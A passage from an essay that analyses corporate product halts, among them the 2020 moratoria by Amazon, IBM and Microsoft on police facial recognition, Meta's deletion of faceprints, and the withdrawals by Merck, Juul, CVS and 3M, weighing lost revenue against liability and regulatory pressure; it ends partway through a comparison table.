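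For two years, Amazon had resisted pressure to stop selling facial recognition to police. In 2018 the ACLU organized a coalition against the sales and published correspondence about them, which it described in *Emails Show How Amazon Is Selling Facial Recognition System to Law Enforcement*. Researchers, members of Congress, investors and some of Amazon's employees asked the company to stop. Amazon's executives replied that nobody should ban a new technology because it might be misused.

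On 25 May 2020 a white police officer in Minneapolis killed George Floyd, a Black man, by kneeling on his neck for several minutes. Protests against police violence spread across the country. Democrats in Congress introduced a police reform bill that would have limited federal use of facial recognition and banned its use with body cameras, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon implements a one-year moratorium on police use of its facial recognition*.

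IBM acted on 8 June, Amazon on 10 June and Microsoft on 11 June. Pisani (2020), in *Amazon Halts Police Use Of Its Facial Recognition Technology For A Year*, noted that Amazon gave no reason for acting when it did. The software was no less accurate than it had been in May, and the evidence of bias was more than a year old. The public mood had changed, which raised R in the cost formula, and the chance of a law had also changed to some extent.

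| | IBM | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it gave up | Offering "general purpose" facial recognition and analysis software | Police use of its facial recognition technology | Future sales of facial recognition to US police departments |
| Customers affected | All | Police | US police departments, none of which was then a customer |
| Exceptions | Existing clients would keep their support | Groups looking for trafficking victims and missing children | None announced |
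| Duration | No end date | One year | Open-ended |
| Condition for ending | None | None, though Amazon hoped Congress would act within the year | A national law "grounded in human rights" |

IBM's halt was the broadest. *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance* (Meyer, 2020) called it the boldest move yet by a large technology company. IBM would also stop developing and researching the technology, according to *IBM will no longer develop facial recognition technology* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2020). *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality* (ASIS International) reported that IBM continued to support its existing clients.

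The three companies also wanted different things from Congress. Krishna's letter, published by IBM (2020), asked for a national dialogue on "whether and how" police should use facial recognition, which left open the possibility that they shouldn't use it at all. Microsoft's Brad Smith wanted a law that permitted the technology under rules. His model was a law that Washington, Microsoft's home state, had passed in March. It required companies to allow testing of their products, and police to get a warrant except in emergencies. Activists wanted outright bans. Microsoft had spent two years lobbying for the kind of law it now set as a condition for selling to police, so its promise was partly a bargaining position.

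### What the promises left out

IBM's phrase "general purpose" covered a standard product that any customer could buy, but arguably not a system that IBM built to order for one government. Biometric Update's *IBM pulls face biometrics and questions their use by law enforcement* promptly noted this distinction and described the company as "mostly" exiting. The letter did not mention fingerprints or other biometric products. It also encouraged police to adopt body cameras and "modern data analytics techniques", and IBM is a large seller of data analytics.

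Smith's promise covered police departments in the United States. A week later, an interviewer pressed him about federal law enforcement agencies. He said only that none were using the technology at the time and that Microsoft would not allow uses that put people's fundamental rights at risk. The ACLU had just released emails showing that Microsoft tried to sell facial recognition to the Drug Enforcement Administration between September 2017 and December 2018. The agency ran a pilot, but criticism of the FBI for using similar software had kept it from buying the product as of November 2018.

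The promise did not cover foreign police or prisons either. Microsoft had already approved the technology for a US prison, but had turned down a California police agency that wanted to scan the face of everyone its officers pulled over. Smith promised additional review for other uses, according to Government Technology. An internal committee already decided such cases, but the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won't sell facial recognition software to police* (2020) reported that its criteria were secret.

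Amazon's two-paragraph announcement did not define "police", so a reader might reasonably have taken the moratorium to cover the FBI, immigration officers and foreign forces. Amazon narrowed the meaning about two weeks later. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* compared archived copies of the company's service terms. The copy from 24 June 2020 did not mention the moratorium, and those from 26 June onwards limited it to criminal investigations.

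### What the police were worth as customers

None of the three companies published its revenue from selling facial recognition to police, so the best evidence of it is one customer's bill. WHYY's *ACLU* noted in 2018 that Amazon did not tell reporters how many agencies used Rekognition.

Washington County paid about $700 to load its photographs and then about $7 a month. An earlier account, based on an email the ACLU obtained through a public records request, gives $400 and $6. Deputies ran more than 1,000 searches in 2018, so at $7 a month each search cost less than nine cents.

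The United States has roughly 18,000 police agencies. If each had paid Amazon $7 a month, the company would have received about $1.5 million a year, which was about two minutes of its revenue in 2020. Most agencies would probably have needed less than Washington County's office, which is large by Oregon standards, but live video would have cost much more to process than still photographs. Even if the average agency had spent $700 a month, the total of $151 million would have been a third of a percent of the cloud division's $45 billion in revenue that year.

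These figures reflect Amazon's prices, but the market could support higher ones. Rekognition was cheaper than systems from NEC and other established suppliers, according to VentureBeat's *Amazon is selling facial recognition technology to U.S. law enforcement*. A cloud company can sell a service for a few dollars a month to win customers who will later pay for storage, video and other software. One of Amazon's account executives wanted to introduce Adzima to a police body camera manufacturer, and Amazon had pitched Rekognition to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Police facial recognition, like Maven for Google, might therefore have led to more business, though how much was unknown. It would have had to grow several hundredfold to matter to Amazon.

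Microsoft gave up even less current revenue, because it had no US police customers. Because it led in the accuracy tests, it may have had the most to gain from entering the market. It was also the only one of the three companies to be threatened. Richard Grenell, who had recently been acting director of national intelligence, tweeted that the government should bar Microsoft from federal contracts, and President Trump retweeted it. No ban followed, but Microsoft held the JEDI contract at the time, so a ban could have made its promise, which cost almost nothing in sales, one of the most expensive in this group of cases.

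Leaving the police market also cost almost nothing. Amazon could enforce its moratorium by changing its terms of service, and it kept selling the same software to everyone else. Refusing one class of customer, or taking that customer back, is unusually cheap with software of this kind compared with a product that has its own factory.

### How the promises have held up

Amazon had given Congress a year to act. The House of Representatives passed the police reform bill, but the Senate never did. In a March 2021 letter, IBM vice president Christopher Padilla was still urging Congress to pass the bill, calling it an opportunity for meaningful change. In May 2021 Amazon extended its moratorium "until further notice" (Reuters, *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software*, 2021) and again gave no explanation.

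The moratorium was still in force in May 2026, when AWS's service terms barred police departments from using Rekognition's face comparison feature in criminal investigations, except to find or identify missing persons. Amazon has kept a one-year promise for nearly six years, longer than a pure cynic would have expected in June 2020. Keeping it has cost the company little, and lifting the moratorium would have revived the campaign.

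The same terms require "law enforcement agencies" that use face comparison in criminal investigations to train their staff, have a person check the evidence before acting on a match, and tell the public how they use the system. These rules would have little purpose if the moratorium covered all such agencies, so Amazon probably distinguishes police departments from other investigators. However, the terms do not define a police department, and the company did not answer when Computer Weekly asked whether the moratorium extended to federal agencies.

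In January 2024, FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool* reported that the FBI was starting a project to find nudity, weapons, explosives and "other identifying information" in images it had lawfully acquired. Amazon replied that Rekognition has many functions that do not involve faces and that nothing in the disclosure showed a violation. That is correct, but neither Amazon nor the Justice Department would say whether the FBI could use the face functions.

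A later project clearly involves faces. FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows* reported that the US Marshals Service was considering using Rekognition to index the faces in its prisoner database and catch duplicate records. Checking records at intake is probably not a criminal investigation, and the Marshals Service may not be a police department in Amazon's sense. The project might therefore not break the moratorium, even though a federal law enforcement agency would be running face searches on Amazon's software. Amazon did not comment on whether the project would breach the moratorium.

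Charles Forrest, a former Amazon employee, alleged in a British lawsuit that the company had sold Rekognition's biometric services to UK law enforcement, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition*. Amazon says it has kept the moratorium worldwide and does not let police use face comparison.

In 2023, the British Home Office hired IBM for £54.7 million to develop a national biometrics platform that would let police and immigration officials match faces. IBM said this was consistent with its 2020 commitment, because it was not offering general-purpose facial recognition and did not support mass surveillance or racial profiling. The contract probably fits the wording of that commitment. But most people who read in 2020 that IBM was quitting facial recognition over police abuses would have been surprised that it could still build a face-matching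 system for the police. The contract was worth about 0.1 percent of IBM's annual revenue, too little to have compelled the company to take it.

Microsoft has extended its restriction to a new kind of product. By 2024 general AI models could interpret photographs, so a customer might have bypassed the restriction by using one to identify people instead of buying face recognition software. That May, Microsoft changed the terms of its Azure OpenAI Service, through which businesses rent OpenAI's models, to forbid facial recognition by or for US police departments. It also barred police anywhere in the world from using the service to identify people in real time with mobile cameras, such as body cameras, in uncontrolled settings. The worldwide rule did not cover fixed cameras or foreign police stations.

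### The specialists that kept selling

Smith warned in 2020 that responsible companies would not serve the country or its Black citizens well by ceding the market to those "not prepared to make a stand". He had an obvious interest in saying so, but he was right that other suppliers would carry on. Police agencies were running searches on systems from Cognitec, Idemia of France and NEC of Japan before Amazon entered the business. The FBI ran more than 52,000 searches in one year before the halts. Amazon was a newcomer with low prices, and its departure did not weaken the established suppliers.

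The best-known supplier since then is Clearview AI, a New York company that has copied billions of face photographs from the internet. It sells police the pictures as well as a way to search them, whereas Amazon's customers searched their own, so an investigator using Clearview can look for somebody who has never been arrested. ICE signed a contract with the company in September 2025, and Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported ICE contracts with Clearview AI for facial recognition technology* quotes a description that puts the database at more than 50 billion facial images. The initial order was about $3.75 million, more than twice what all 18,000 US police agencies would have paid Amazon in a year at Washington County's rate. Clearview is private and does not publish full accounts, so its profit is unknown.

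The Marshals Service and some FBI staff also use Clearview. GAO (2023), the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, asked the FBI to clarify whether those staff needed training, and the bureau adopted a policy that December. NEC supplies Mobile Fortify, an app immigration officers use to scan people's faces in the street.

Not all of this is displacement. Clearview had hundreds of police customers before June 2020, and its product does something Rekognition did not. Immigration enforcement has also expanded for political reasons. Nobody has shown how many agencies left Amazon for a rival, and Courthouse News noted in 2021 that it was unclear how much police had used Rekognition.

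The halts may still have had some effect on small police departments. Mary Bruington, who directed the public defender's office in Washington County, worried that Rekognition's low price and ease of use would tempt police forces to experiment with a system they did not fully understand. A small department that would have spent $7 a month on Amazon's service may not have had the budget for NEC's. By that reasoning, a halt by the cheapest supplier reduces total use somewhat even when every rival keeps selling. It has little effect on large federal agencies, which can afford the alternatives.

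A treaty restricted DuPont's rivals as well as DuPont, but facial recognition suppliers face only a patchwork of state and city laws. Federal policy is also unfinished. According to GAO, as of March 2026 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives had no way of its own to track which outside face recognition systems its employees used, because the Justice Department had put its final policy on hold.

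### Facebook deletes a billion faceprints

In November 2021 Facebook's parent company, newly renamed Meta, closed the system that recognized people in Facebook users' photographs and suggested their names. It said it would delete the faceprints of more than a billion people. Over a third of Facebook's daily users had opted in, so this halt affected far more people than the three of 2020. It removed a feature for everybody instead of refusing one kind of customer.

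Facebook did not charge for face tagging, and advertisers could reach users just as well without it. The main financial reason to end it was to avoid liability. An Illinois law lets people sue companies that collect their faceprints without consent, and Facebook had recently agreed to pay $650 million to settle a case under it. Shutting down the system limited future claims, but Texas still sued over the old feature in 2022, and Meta, Facebook's parent company, settled for $1.4 billion in 2024. The two settlements totaled more than $2 billion, which suggests the company removed the feature more to limit its legal risk than out of restraint.

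Deleting the faceprints was a stronger step than changing terms of service, because Meta could not simply switch the old system back on. But it kept the photographs and had the engineers to make new faceprints from them. It also said in 2021 that it still saw facial recognition as a powerful tool for some purposes.

In October 2024 Meta began testing face recognition to detect advertisements that misused celebrities' pictures and to help people recover locked accounts. In February 2026 the New York Times reported that the company planned to add face recognition to its smart glasses, so that wearers could identify people and get information about them from an AI assistant. The newspaper also described an internal memo in favor of launching during political turmoil, when the campaign groups likely to object would be busy with other things.

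Facial recognition had become more valuable to Meta, although the legal risk in Illinois and Texas remained and identifying people in front of a camera is more intrusive than suggesting a name for a photograph. In 2021 Meta's first smart glasses had been on sale for two months, and face tagging was an old feature that its website did not need. By 2026 Meta was counting on the glasses as one of its next big products, and facial recognition could help sell them.

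## Halts that cost more at Merck, Juul, CVS and 3M

DuPont, Monsanto, Google and the facial recognition vendors all gave up small shares of their revenue, so their halts can't refute the claim that companies only halt products peripheral to their business. Merck and Juul are better tests because Merck withdrew a drug that supplied about 11 percent of its sales, and Juul stopped selling the flavor that reportedly made up 70 percent of its pod sales. CVS and 3M each gave up more than a billion dollars in yearly sales, but this was less than 4 percent of each company's revenue. Most of these companies faced lawsuits or an expected ban, so it is unclear whether they would have stopped otherwise.

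### Merck withdraws Vioxx

Vioxx was Merck's brand name for rofecoxib, a painkiller for arthritis and acute pain. Older painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen block two related enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 relieves pain and swelling, but blocking COX-1 weakens the stomach's protection and can cause ulcers and bleeding. Vioxx acted mainly on COX-2, so it was less likely to harm the stomach.

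On 30 September 2004 Merck (2004) announced that it was withdrawing Vioxx worldwide, effective immediately. The drug had been sold in the United States since 1999. In 2003 it brought in $2.5 billion of Merck's total sales of about $22.5 billion.

The evidence came from APPROVe, a trial Merck had set up to test whether Vioxx kept polyps in the large bowel from coming back. About 2,600 people with a history of polyps took either 25 milligrams of Vioxx or a placebo for up to three years, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. The two groups had similar numbers of heart attacks and strokes for the first 18 months, but the Vioxx group had more after that. *A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* reports that, in total, 46 patients on Vioxx and 26 on placebo had blood-clot events. If the groups were of equal size, that is about 3.6 percent of the Vioxx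 patients and 2.0 percent of the placebo patients.

The FDA said in its *Vioxx (rofecoxib) Questions and Answers* (2004), published the same day, that it had not required Merck to withdraw the drug. Merck's chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, said the company could probably have kept selling it with a new label, but that patients had alternatives and the data raised questions.

Gilmartin may have been right about the label. In February 2005 a panel of FDA advisers voted 17 to 15 that Vioxx could return to the market, though Merck never brought it back. Two months after the vote, the FDA asked Pfizer to withdraw Bextra, a similar drug, but let it keep selling another, Celebrex, with a stronger warning. In September 2004, therefore, Merck faced a real chance of a ban, but not a near certainty.

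Merck's shares fell 27 percent, to $33, on the day it withdrew Vioxx, according to California Healthline's *Merck Withdraws Vioxx From Market Over Safety Concerns*. In early trading the company lost about $26 billion of its market value, according to PBS (2004). Merck expected the withdrawal to cut its 2004 earnings by 50 to 60 cents a share, or 16 to 19 percent, even though only three months of the year remained. That estimate included lost sales, unsold stock and returns from customers.

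The fall in Merck's market value overstates what the halt itself cost. If half of Vioxx's revenue was profit and Merck had nine more years before generic copies arrived, those profits were worth about $7.2 billion at a 10 percent discount rate. Even at an 80 percent margin, they would have been worth $11.5 billion, less than half of what shareholders lost. Investors probably also doubted Merck's other products and expected lawsuits from people who had already taken Vioxx. The trial result would have caused much of that damage even if Merck had kept the drug on sale.

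The trial also reduced what Merck could have earned by continuing to sell the drug. If a new warning had halved sales to $1.25 billion a year, Merck might have made $625 million in annual profit. If a million people had then stayed on the drug for three years, roughly 15,000 of them would have had a heart attack, stroke or similar event because of it, at the trial's rates. If Merck had paid $100,000 in damages for each, the payments would have averaged about $500 million a year, or four-fifths of the profit, and at $200,000 each they would have exceeded it.

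All these inputs are guesses, and a clear warning on the label would have helped Merck in court. But the calculation shows how D, the liability a company avoids by stopping, can cancel most of the value of a product with billions in sales. Although Vioxx was a large part of Merck's business, giving it up in September 2004 may have cost Merck little compared with continuing to sell it.

Merck had a possible substitute in Arcoxia, another drug that acted mainly on COX-2. Arcoxia was approved in 47 countries, and Merck was seeking approval in the United States. But the cardiovascular risk might have applied to the whole class of drugs, and Arcoxia never reached American pharmacies. Many American patients who gave up Vioxx had to switch to products from Merck's competitors. Unlike DuPont, which could expect to sell its own replacements for CFCs, Merck could not count on selling a substitute in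 its largest market.

### The warning from VIGOR

Merck's critics object less to the decision in 2004 than to the company's conduct in the four years before it. In 2000 Merck released the results of VIGOR, a trial that compared Vioxx with naproxen in over 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Vioxx caused fewer serious stomach problems, but 0.5 percent of the patients taking it had heart attacks, compared with 0.1 percent of those on naproxen, according to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases*. In a trial of that size, those rates amount to roughly 20 heart attacks on Vioxx and 4 on naproxen.

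VIGOR had no placebo group, so it couldn't show whether Vioxx caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. The published report favored the second explanation. To account for the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent four in five heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. But there were so few heart attacks that chance could have exaggerated the gap. Merck also pointed to earlier trials in which Vioxx patients had no more cardiovascular trouble than patients on a placebo or on painkillers other than naproxen.

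Merck submitted the VIGOR results to the FDA in June 2000. Other researchers raised concerns in 2001. *Reporting bias in medical research* describes a 2002 analysis that included unpublished data from FDA reports and found a statistically significant increase in serious cardiovascular events. Warnings went onto the label in April 2002, and Merck kept selling the drug for another 29 months.

Merck may have come out ahead financially by waiting. If sales held at the 2003 rate, it sold about $6 billion of Vioxx in those 29 months. In November 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the American lawsuits, which covered the drug's whole time on the market. Profit was less than sales, and Merck also had heavy legal bills, so it isn't certain that the delay was profitable. But the threat of lawsuits clearly wasn't enough to make Merck stop in 2002.

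Some of the criticism concerns honesty rather than timing. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, an article on ghostwriting in medicine, describes another Vioxx trial, Advantage, whose published results omitted some participants' deaths. The trial paper's first author, Jeffrey Lisse, said that Merck had designed, paid for and run the trial and had written the initial paper. The same article cites an estimate that Vioxx caused as many as 120,000 heart attacks, strokes and similar events among Americans, 40,000 to 60,000 of them fatal.

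Heinley (2006), in *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx*, replied for the company that any suggestion of improper conduct was "simply false" and that its marketing had given accurate information about benefits and risks. Heinley was answering an article on drug advertising and did not discuss the omitted deaths. To its credit, Merck ran the long trial that exposed the danger, and it withdrew the drug when it might have negotiated with the FDA over a label. But for four years it had chosen the more comfortable reading of VIGOR while patients bore the risk.

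### Juul and its mint pods

Juul Labs earned nearly all its revenue from a small electronic cigarette that heats nicotine liquid from replaceable pods. On 7 November 2019 it said it would stop selling mint pods in the United States. Mint was its best-selling flavor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Juul stops selling mint-flavored vape pods in U.S., keeps menthol* (2019). CSP Daily News, a trade publication for convenience stores, cited a CNBC report that mint made up 70 percent of pod sales.

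Juul cited evidence of harm as its reason for the halt. New research that week showed that Juul was the most popular brand among high school students who vaped and that many of them preferred mint. One in four high school students had used an e-cigarette in the previous month. Juul's chief executive, K.C. Crosthwaite, called the results "unacceptable".

A year earlier, Juul had made a similar but less costly move. In November 2018 it stopped taking store orders for mango, fruit, creme and cucumber pods (Price, 2018, *E-Cigarette Company Juul Will Stop Selling Most of Its Flavored Pods*). It kept selling those flavors online until October 2019 and kept mint, menthol and tobacco in stores throughout. Some of mint's 70 percent share presumably came from customers who could no longer find mango in stores. If so, the halt moved buyers to another Juul product, which is one reason the company could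 afford it.

By November 2019, it had become harder for Juul to keep selling mint pods. The FDA was preparing to remove most e-cigarette flavors, including mint, and Walmart and Walgreens had said they would stop selling e-cigarettes, according to a news roundup by KFF Health News. *JUUL's 2019 removal of mint-flavored pods and changes to the retail environment* (Gaber, Gammon and colleagues, 2022) describes both of Juul's flavor halts as responses to investigations and lawsuits. Matthew Myers, president of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, accused Juul of seeking publicity for something regulators would soon require, in the group's *Juul's Decision to End Sales of Mint Pods Is Not a Substitute* (2019).

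Myers was right about the timing. In January 2020 the FDA announced that it would act against flavored pods other than tobacco and menthol, and enforcement began on 6 February, 91 days after Juul stopped selling mint pods. If mint was 70 percent of its pod sales, Juul gave up at most about 17 percent of one year's sales. If half of the mint buyers switched to Juul's menthol or tobacco pods, the loss was nearer 9 percent. Either loss is substantial for a struggling company, but far less than the 70 percent that makes this case look like a decisive counterexample.

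Juul could not have known exactly when the final policy would come or which flavors it would exempt. The Trump administration had said in September that it planned to remove menthol and every other flavor except tobacco. Juul may have hoped that giving up mint would help save menthol, and the final policy did exempt menthol. No public evidence shows that the halt influenced that decision.

Juul was a private company, so it had no share price to measure the reaction. The closest evidence comes from the cigarette maker Altria, which paid $12.8 billion for 35 percent of Juul in December 2018. Altria wrote down that stake by $4.5 billion a week before the mint announcement. Investors had therefore already concluded that much of Juul's expected growth was gone, including much of the growth that mint might have brought.

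Many teenagers moved to products that neither Juul nor the FDA had restricted. The FDA's 2020 policy did not cover flavored disposable e-cigarettes, and by 2021 the disposable brand Puff Bar was the most popular among high school students who vaped. Youth vaping fell in 2020, but the fall can't be credited to Juul alone, because Congress had also raised the minimum age for buying tobacco to 21 and the pandemic had closed schools.

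After Juul stopped selling mint pods, it still faced claims over products it had already sold. In 2022 it agreed to pay more than 30 states nearly $440 million over its marketing to young people, and in 2023 it agreed to pay $462 million to six more states and the District of Columbia. The FDA authorized its tobacco and menthol pods in July 2025. Juul survived, but its business was much smaller than investors had expected in 2018.

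### CVS stops selling cigarettes

CVS Caremark, then the second-largest drugstore chain in the United States, had much less to fear from courts and regulators. On 5 February 2014 it said it would stop selling cigarettes, cigars and chewing tobacco in its more than 7,600 stores by 1 October (Felberbaum, 2014, *CVS Caremark plans to stop tobacco products sales*). The harm from smoking had been beyond dispute for decades. San Francisco and Boston had banned tobacco sales in pharmacies, but no national ban was near, and people who sued over smoking usually sued the manufacturers.

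CVS expected to lose about $2 billion in sales a year, or 1.6 percent of its revenue. According to Chain Store Age, the company described this as revenue "from the tobacco shopper", so the figure probably included other things that smokers bought on the same visit.

Tobacco made up a larger share of CVS's profit than of its revenue, because much of the revenue came from handling prescriptions for insurers and employers, a business with thin margins. CVS put the yearly loss at 17 cents a share, about 4 percent of the roughly $4.40 it expected to earn in 2014. Most people would still call that peripheral. The market was also shrinking, since the proportion of American adults who smoked had fallen from about 42 percent in 1965 to 18 percent, according to Drug Store News.

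CVS told investors that it had found other opportunities to offset the lost profit, and it left its 2014 earnings forecast and five-year projections unchanged. It was trying to become a health-care company as well as a shop, with clinics in its stores and partnerships with doctors and hospitals. Its chief medical officer, Troyen Brennan, expected the decision to give it a "competitive advantage" in making deals with physicians, according to a Forbes report quoted by PBS. The American Medical Association and other medical bodies had already said that pharmacies should not sell tobacco.

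CVS needed about 4 percent more ordinary business, or around $5 billion in revenue a year, to replace 4 percent of its profit at its average margin. Its revenue grew by almost 10 percent in 2014, to about $139 billion. Most of that growth would surely have happened anyway, and no outsider can tell which health-care contracts CVS won because it had stopped selling cigarettes. But if the decision helped it win even a few large contracts, R in the cost formula could have covered the whole loss.

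Walgreens and Walmart kept selling tobacco, so smokers could buy it elsewhere. In a 2017 paper in the American Journal of Public Health, Jennifer Polinski and colleagues used records of household purchases to study whether they did. They found that smokers who had bought cigarettes only at CVS were 38 percent more likely to stop buying cigarettes after CVS stopped selling tobacco. The finding is plausible, because people who intend to quit often buy on impulse when they see cigarettes at a till. But the researchers worked for CVS, and a household that stops recording cigarette purchases has not necessarily stopped smoking. CVS also accounted for only a small part of national cigarette sales, so even a large effect on its customers would change total sales only slightly.

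CVS comes closest of these companies to having stopped on principle. It could legally have continued, as its rivals did, and it faced no major lawsuits. But it also had a commercial reason to stop and little to lose.

### 3M leaves the chemicals business it pioneered

3M gave up per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS), a large family of fluorine-based chemicals, in two stages, 22 years apart. Their strong carbon-fluorine bonds make them resistant to heat, oil and water. They also hardly break down in nature, and some build up in blood and body tissue. One of them, PFOS, went into Scotchgard fabric protector, food packaging and firefighting foam.

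| | First halt | Second halt |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | May 2000 | December 2022 |
| What 3M gave up | PFOS and closely related chemicals | All PFAS manufacturing |
| Yearly sales | About $320 million | About $1.3 billion |
| Share of company sales | About 2% | Just under 4% |
| Expected exit charges | About $200 million | $1.3 billion to $2.3 billion |
| Planned end of production | Mostly by the end of 2000 | End of 2025 |
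| Actual end of production | Mostly by the end of 2002 in the United States | End of 2025 |

In its first announcement, 3M (2000) said the products were safe and that it was acting on "principles of responsible environmental management". New tests could detect the chemical at very low levels in people and the environment around the world. About 1,500 of 3M's 71,000 employees had jobs connected with the products. 3M's shares rose by $4.125 that day, or nearly 5 percent, according to edie's *Phase-out of POP-like chemical turns spotlight on fluorocarbons*. This suggests investors were not worried, though one day's rise can have many causes.

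3M decided to stop after negotiations with the EPA, according to EHS Today's *3M To Phase Out Chemicals Used in Scotchgard Line* (2000). But *3M and the Withdrawal of PFOS* (Higgins, 2003) makes a good case that the agency could not have banned PFOS at the time. The law required the EPA to prove that an existing chemical posed an unreasonable risk and to weigh the cost of a ban and the safety of any replacements. The agency had spent nearly ten years preparing a ban on asbestos, whose dangers were far better known, and a court threw out most of that ban in 1991. An EPA official told Higgins that action on PFOS would have been "difficult and time consuming at best".

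Higgins also concludes that lawsuits played only a minor role. People's exposure was far below the doses that had harmed laboratory animals, so a plaintiff would have struggled to show injury. He concludes that 3M mainly wanted to protect its reputation for environmental responsibility, and that officials and environmentalists believed the company wanted to do the right thing. If he is right, 3M gave up the business when neither a ban nor serious litigation was imminent.

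There are reasons to doubt part of this. Higgins relied partly on interviews with 3M and people who had dealt with it, before years of litigation made more of its records public. Mother Jones' *Coming Clean* (2001) had already raised the question of whether 3M and DuPont had ignored evidence of health risks. In 2006, 3M paid more than $1.5 million to settle EPA charges over 244 alleged violations of chemical law, some involving late reports about risks. Higgins himself noted that continued production would increase exposure and make a successful lawsuit more likely. Even if managers expected no lawsuit soon, they could have seen that a chemical that never breaks down could create claims for decades.

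The legal threat was also greater in the long run. Governments were already negotiating a treaty on persistent pollutants in 2000, and they added PFOS to it in 2009. 3M could therefore have expected to lose some of the later profits anyway, even if Higgins is right that the EPA posed no immediate threat.

After 3M stopped making PFOS, it replaced it in Scotchgard with another PFAS chemical and kept making other kinds for 22 years. In that first halt, 3M also stopped making PFOA, a related chemical that DuPont bought from it to make Teflon, so DuPont began making its own at a plant in North Carolina in 2002. A count of 3M's rivals would miss this displacement because DuPont was a customer.

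### The second exit and the lawsuits

3M was under heavy legal pressure by December 2022, when it announced that it would stop making PFAS. It gave "accelerating regulatory trends" as one reason (3M, 2022). Five European countries were about to propose restrictions on the whole family of chemicals, and thousands of lawsuits over contaminated water were pending. Six months later, 3M agreed to pay American public water suppliers between $10.5 billion and $12.5 billion in instalments until 2036.

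3M estimated the business's profit margin at about 16 percent before interest, taxes and depreciation. On sales of $1.3 billion, that is about $208 million a year. The water settlement alone equals 50 to 60 years of such profits. Stopping in 2022 could not cancel claims over chemicals 3M had already sold, but managers had learned from the lawsuits how expensive new claims might be. New liability equal to even a fiftieth of the water settlement each year would have wiped out the profit from continued production.

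3M expected exit charges of $1.3 billion to $2.3 billion, which was large for a business of that size. It expected 70 to 80 percent of the charges to be non-cash, mostly write-downs of plants it had already paid for, which left between $260 million and $690 million in cash. V in the cost formula already includes the profits those plants would have earned, so adding the full write-down to A would count much of the same loss twice.

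3M met its deadline to stop making PFAS by the end of 2025, according to its *Form 10-K* for that year and The Minnesota Star Tribune's *3M ends PFAS manufacturing on schedule* (2026). Sales of the chemicals fell from $1,289 million in 2023 to $669 million in 2025, and the business lost $641 million in total over the three years. 3M left these losses out of the adjusted profits it presented to investors, which made the exit less visible in its headline results.

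The company had made a weaker promise about using PFAS, saying only that it would "work to discontinue" them in its products by the same date. In *3M promised to phase out PFAS by the end of 2025* (February 2026), ChemSec, a group that campaigns against hazardous chemicals, counted about 14,000 3M products that still contained PFAS. 3M had removed them from almost 7,000 others, mainly abrasives and tapes. 3M says some of the remaining PFAS are in parts it buys, such as lithium-ion batteries and circuit boards, and that industry standards sometimes require them. That is a fair explanation for batteries, but ChemSec could not rule out that 3M was also buying PFAS to replace what it used to make.

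The lawsuits have continued. In November 2026, 3M agreed to pay up to $7.35 billion over nine years to as many as 120,000 people who say contaminated groundwater made them ill (Boone, 2026, *3M agrees to pay more than $7 billion to settle 'forever chemical'*). It did not admit liability, and it can cancel the agreement if too few people join. 3M (2026) called the deal a "broad resolution". With an earlier $450 million settlement with New Jersey, these three agreements could cost between $18.3 billion and $20.3 billion. That is about 60 years of PFOS sales at the 2000 level, though the settlements also cover other PFAS.

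3M's PFOS business supplied only about 2 percent of the company's sales when 3M halted it, but the later settlements showed that even so small a business could threaten a large part of the company's value.

### Liability as a reason to halt

Merck, Juul and 3M all paid large settlements after stopping, because a halt prevents only the claims that would have come from further sales. Those claims can be more expensive, because a company that keeps selling after it has strong evidence of harm gives juries a reason to award punitive damages, which are added to the victim's compensation to punish the seller. Once Merck had the APPROVe results, further sales would have carried that risk.

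Managers may also hesitate to halt a product because doing so could look like a confession. In the United States, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence reduces that risk, since plaintiffs generally can't use a later safety measure to prove that a company was at fault or that its product was defective. But former customers still learn from a public withdrawal that something may be wrong, and thousands of people sued Merck after hearing the news.

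Liability restrains companies best when victims can identify both the injury and the company responsible. Heart attacks are common in the general population, so it took a placebo-controlled trial to link those among Vioxx patients to the drug. Claims over PFAS contamination took decades to reach billions of dollars. In such cases, a company can earn money for years before it considers the risk of being sued, and managers who will have retired by then have even less reason to care.

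The companies also gave up more when legal pressure was greater. CVS, and 3M in its first halt, faced the least pressure, and each gave up about 2 percent of its sales. Merck gave up 11 percent when lawsuits were almost certain and a ban was possible. Juul stopped selling most of its pods when a ban was about three months away. Five decisions at four companies are far too few to establish a pattern, especially since they are all well-known cases. But none of these companies gave up its main product without the prospect of a ban or major lawsuits, which would be the hardest case for the peripherality claim to explain.

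## Does restraint happen only when little revenue is at stake?

A company can halt a large product line at a small loss if a ban is coming anyway, if lawsuits would consume the profits, or if its customers will buy something else from it. The usual argument that companies show restraint only when little revenue is at stake rests on two premises, that the famous halts involved small lines and that companies avoid large losses. Both are mostly true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a line's revenue can be much larger than the loss from halting it.

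Merck was roughly in that position with Vioxx, because damages might have absorbed most of the profit from further sales. The sceptic's argument works only if halting a large line always causes a large loss. The premises support only the claim that companies tend to halt a line when the cost of doing so, C, is small beside F, the value of the whole company. There are exceptions because managers misjudge costs and some owners care about other things.

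### The cases compared

The table compares twelve halts. The entries for regulatory threat and liability are judgements about how things looked when each company announced its decision.

| Halt | Revenue share | Growth option | Substitute | Regulatory threat | Liability | Scope | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont, CFCs, 1988 | About 2% | Small | HFCs and HCFCs, in development | High | Unclear | All CFCs, no date at first | None |
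| Monsanto, sterile seed, 1999 | None | Possibly large, very uncertain | Patents, contracts, hybrids | High in some countries, low in the US | Low | Sterile seed, but not trait switching | Wording narrowed in 2005, corrected in 2006 |
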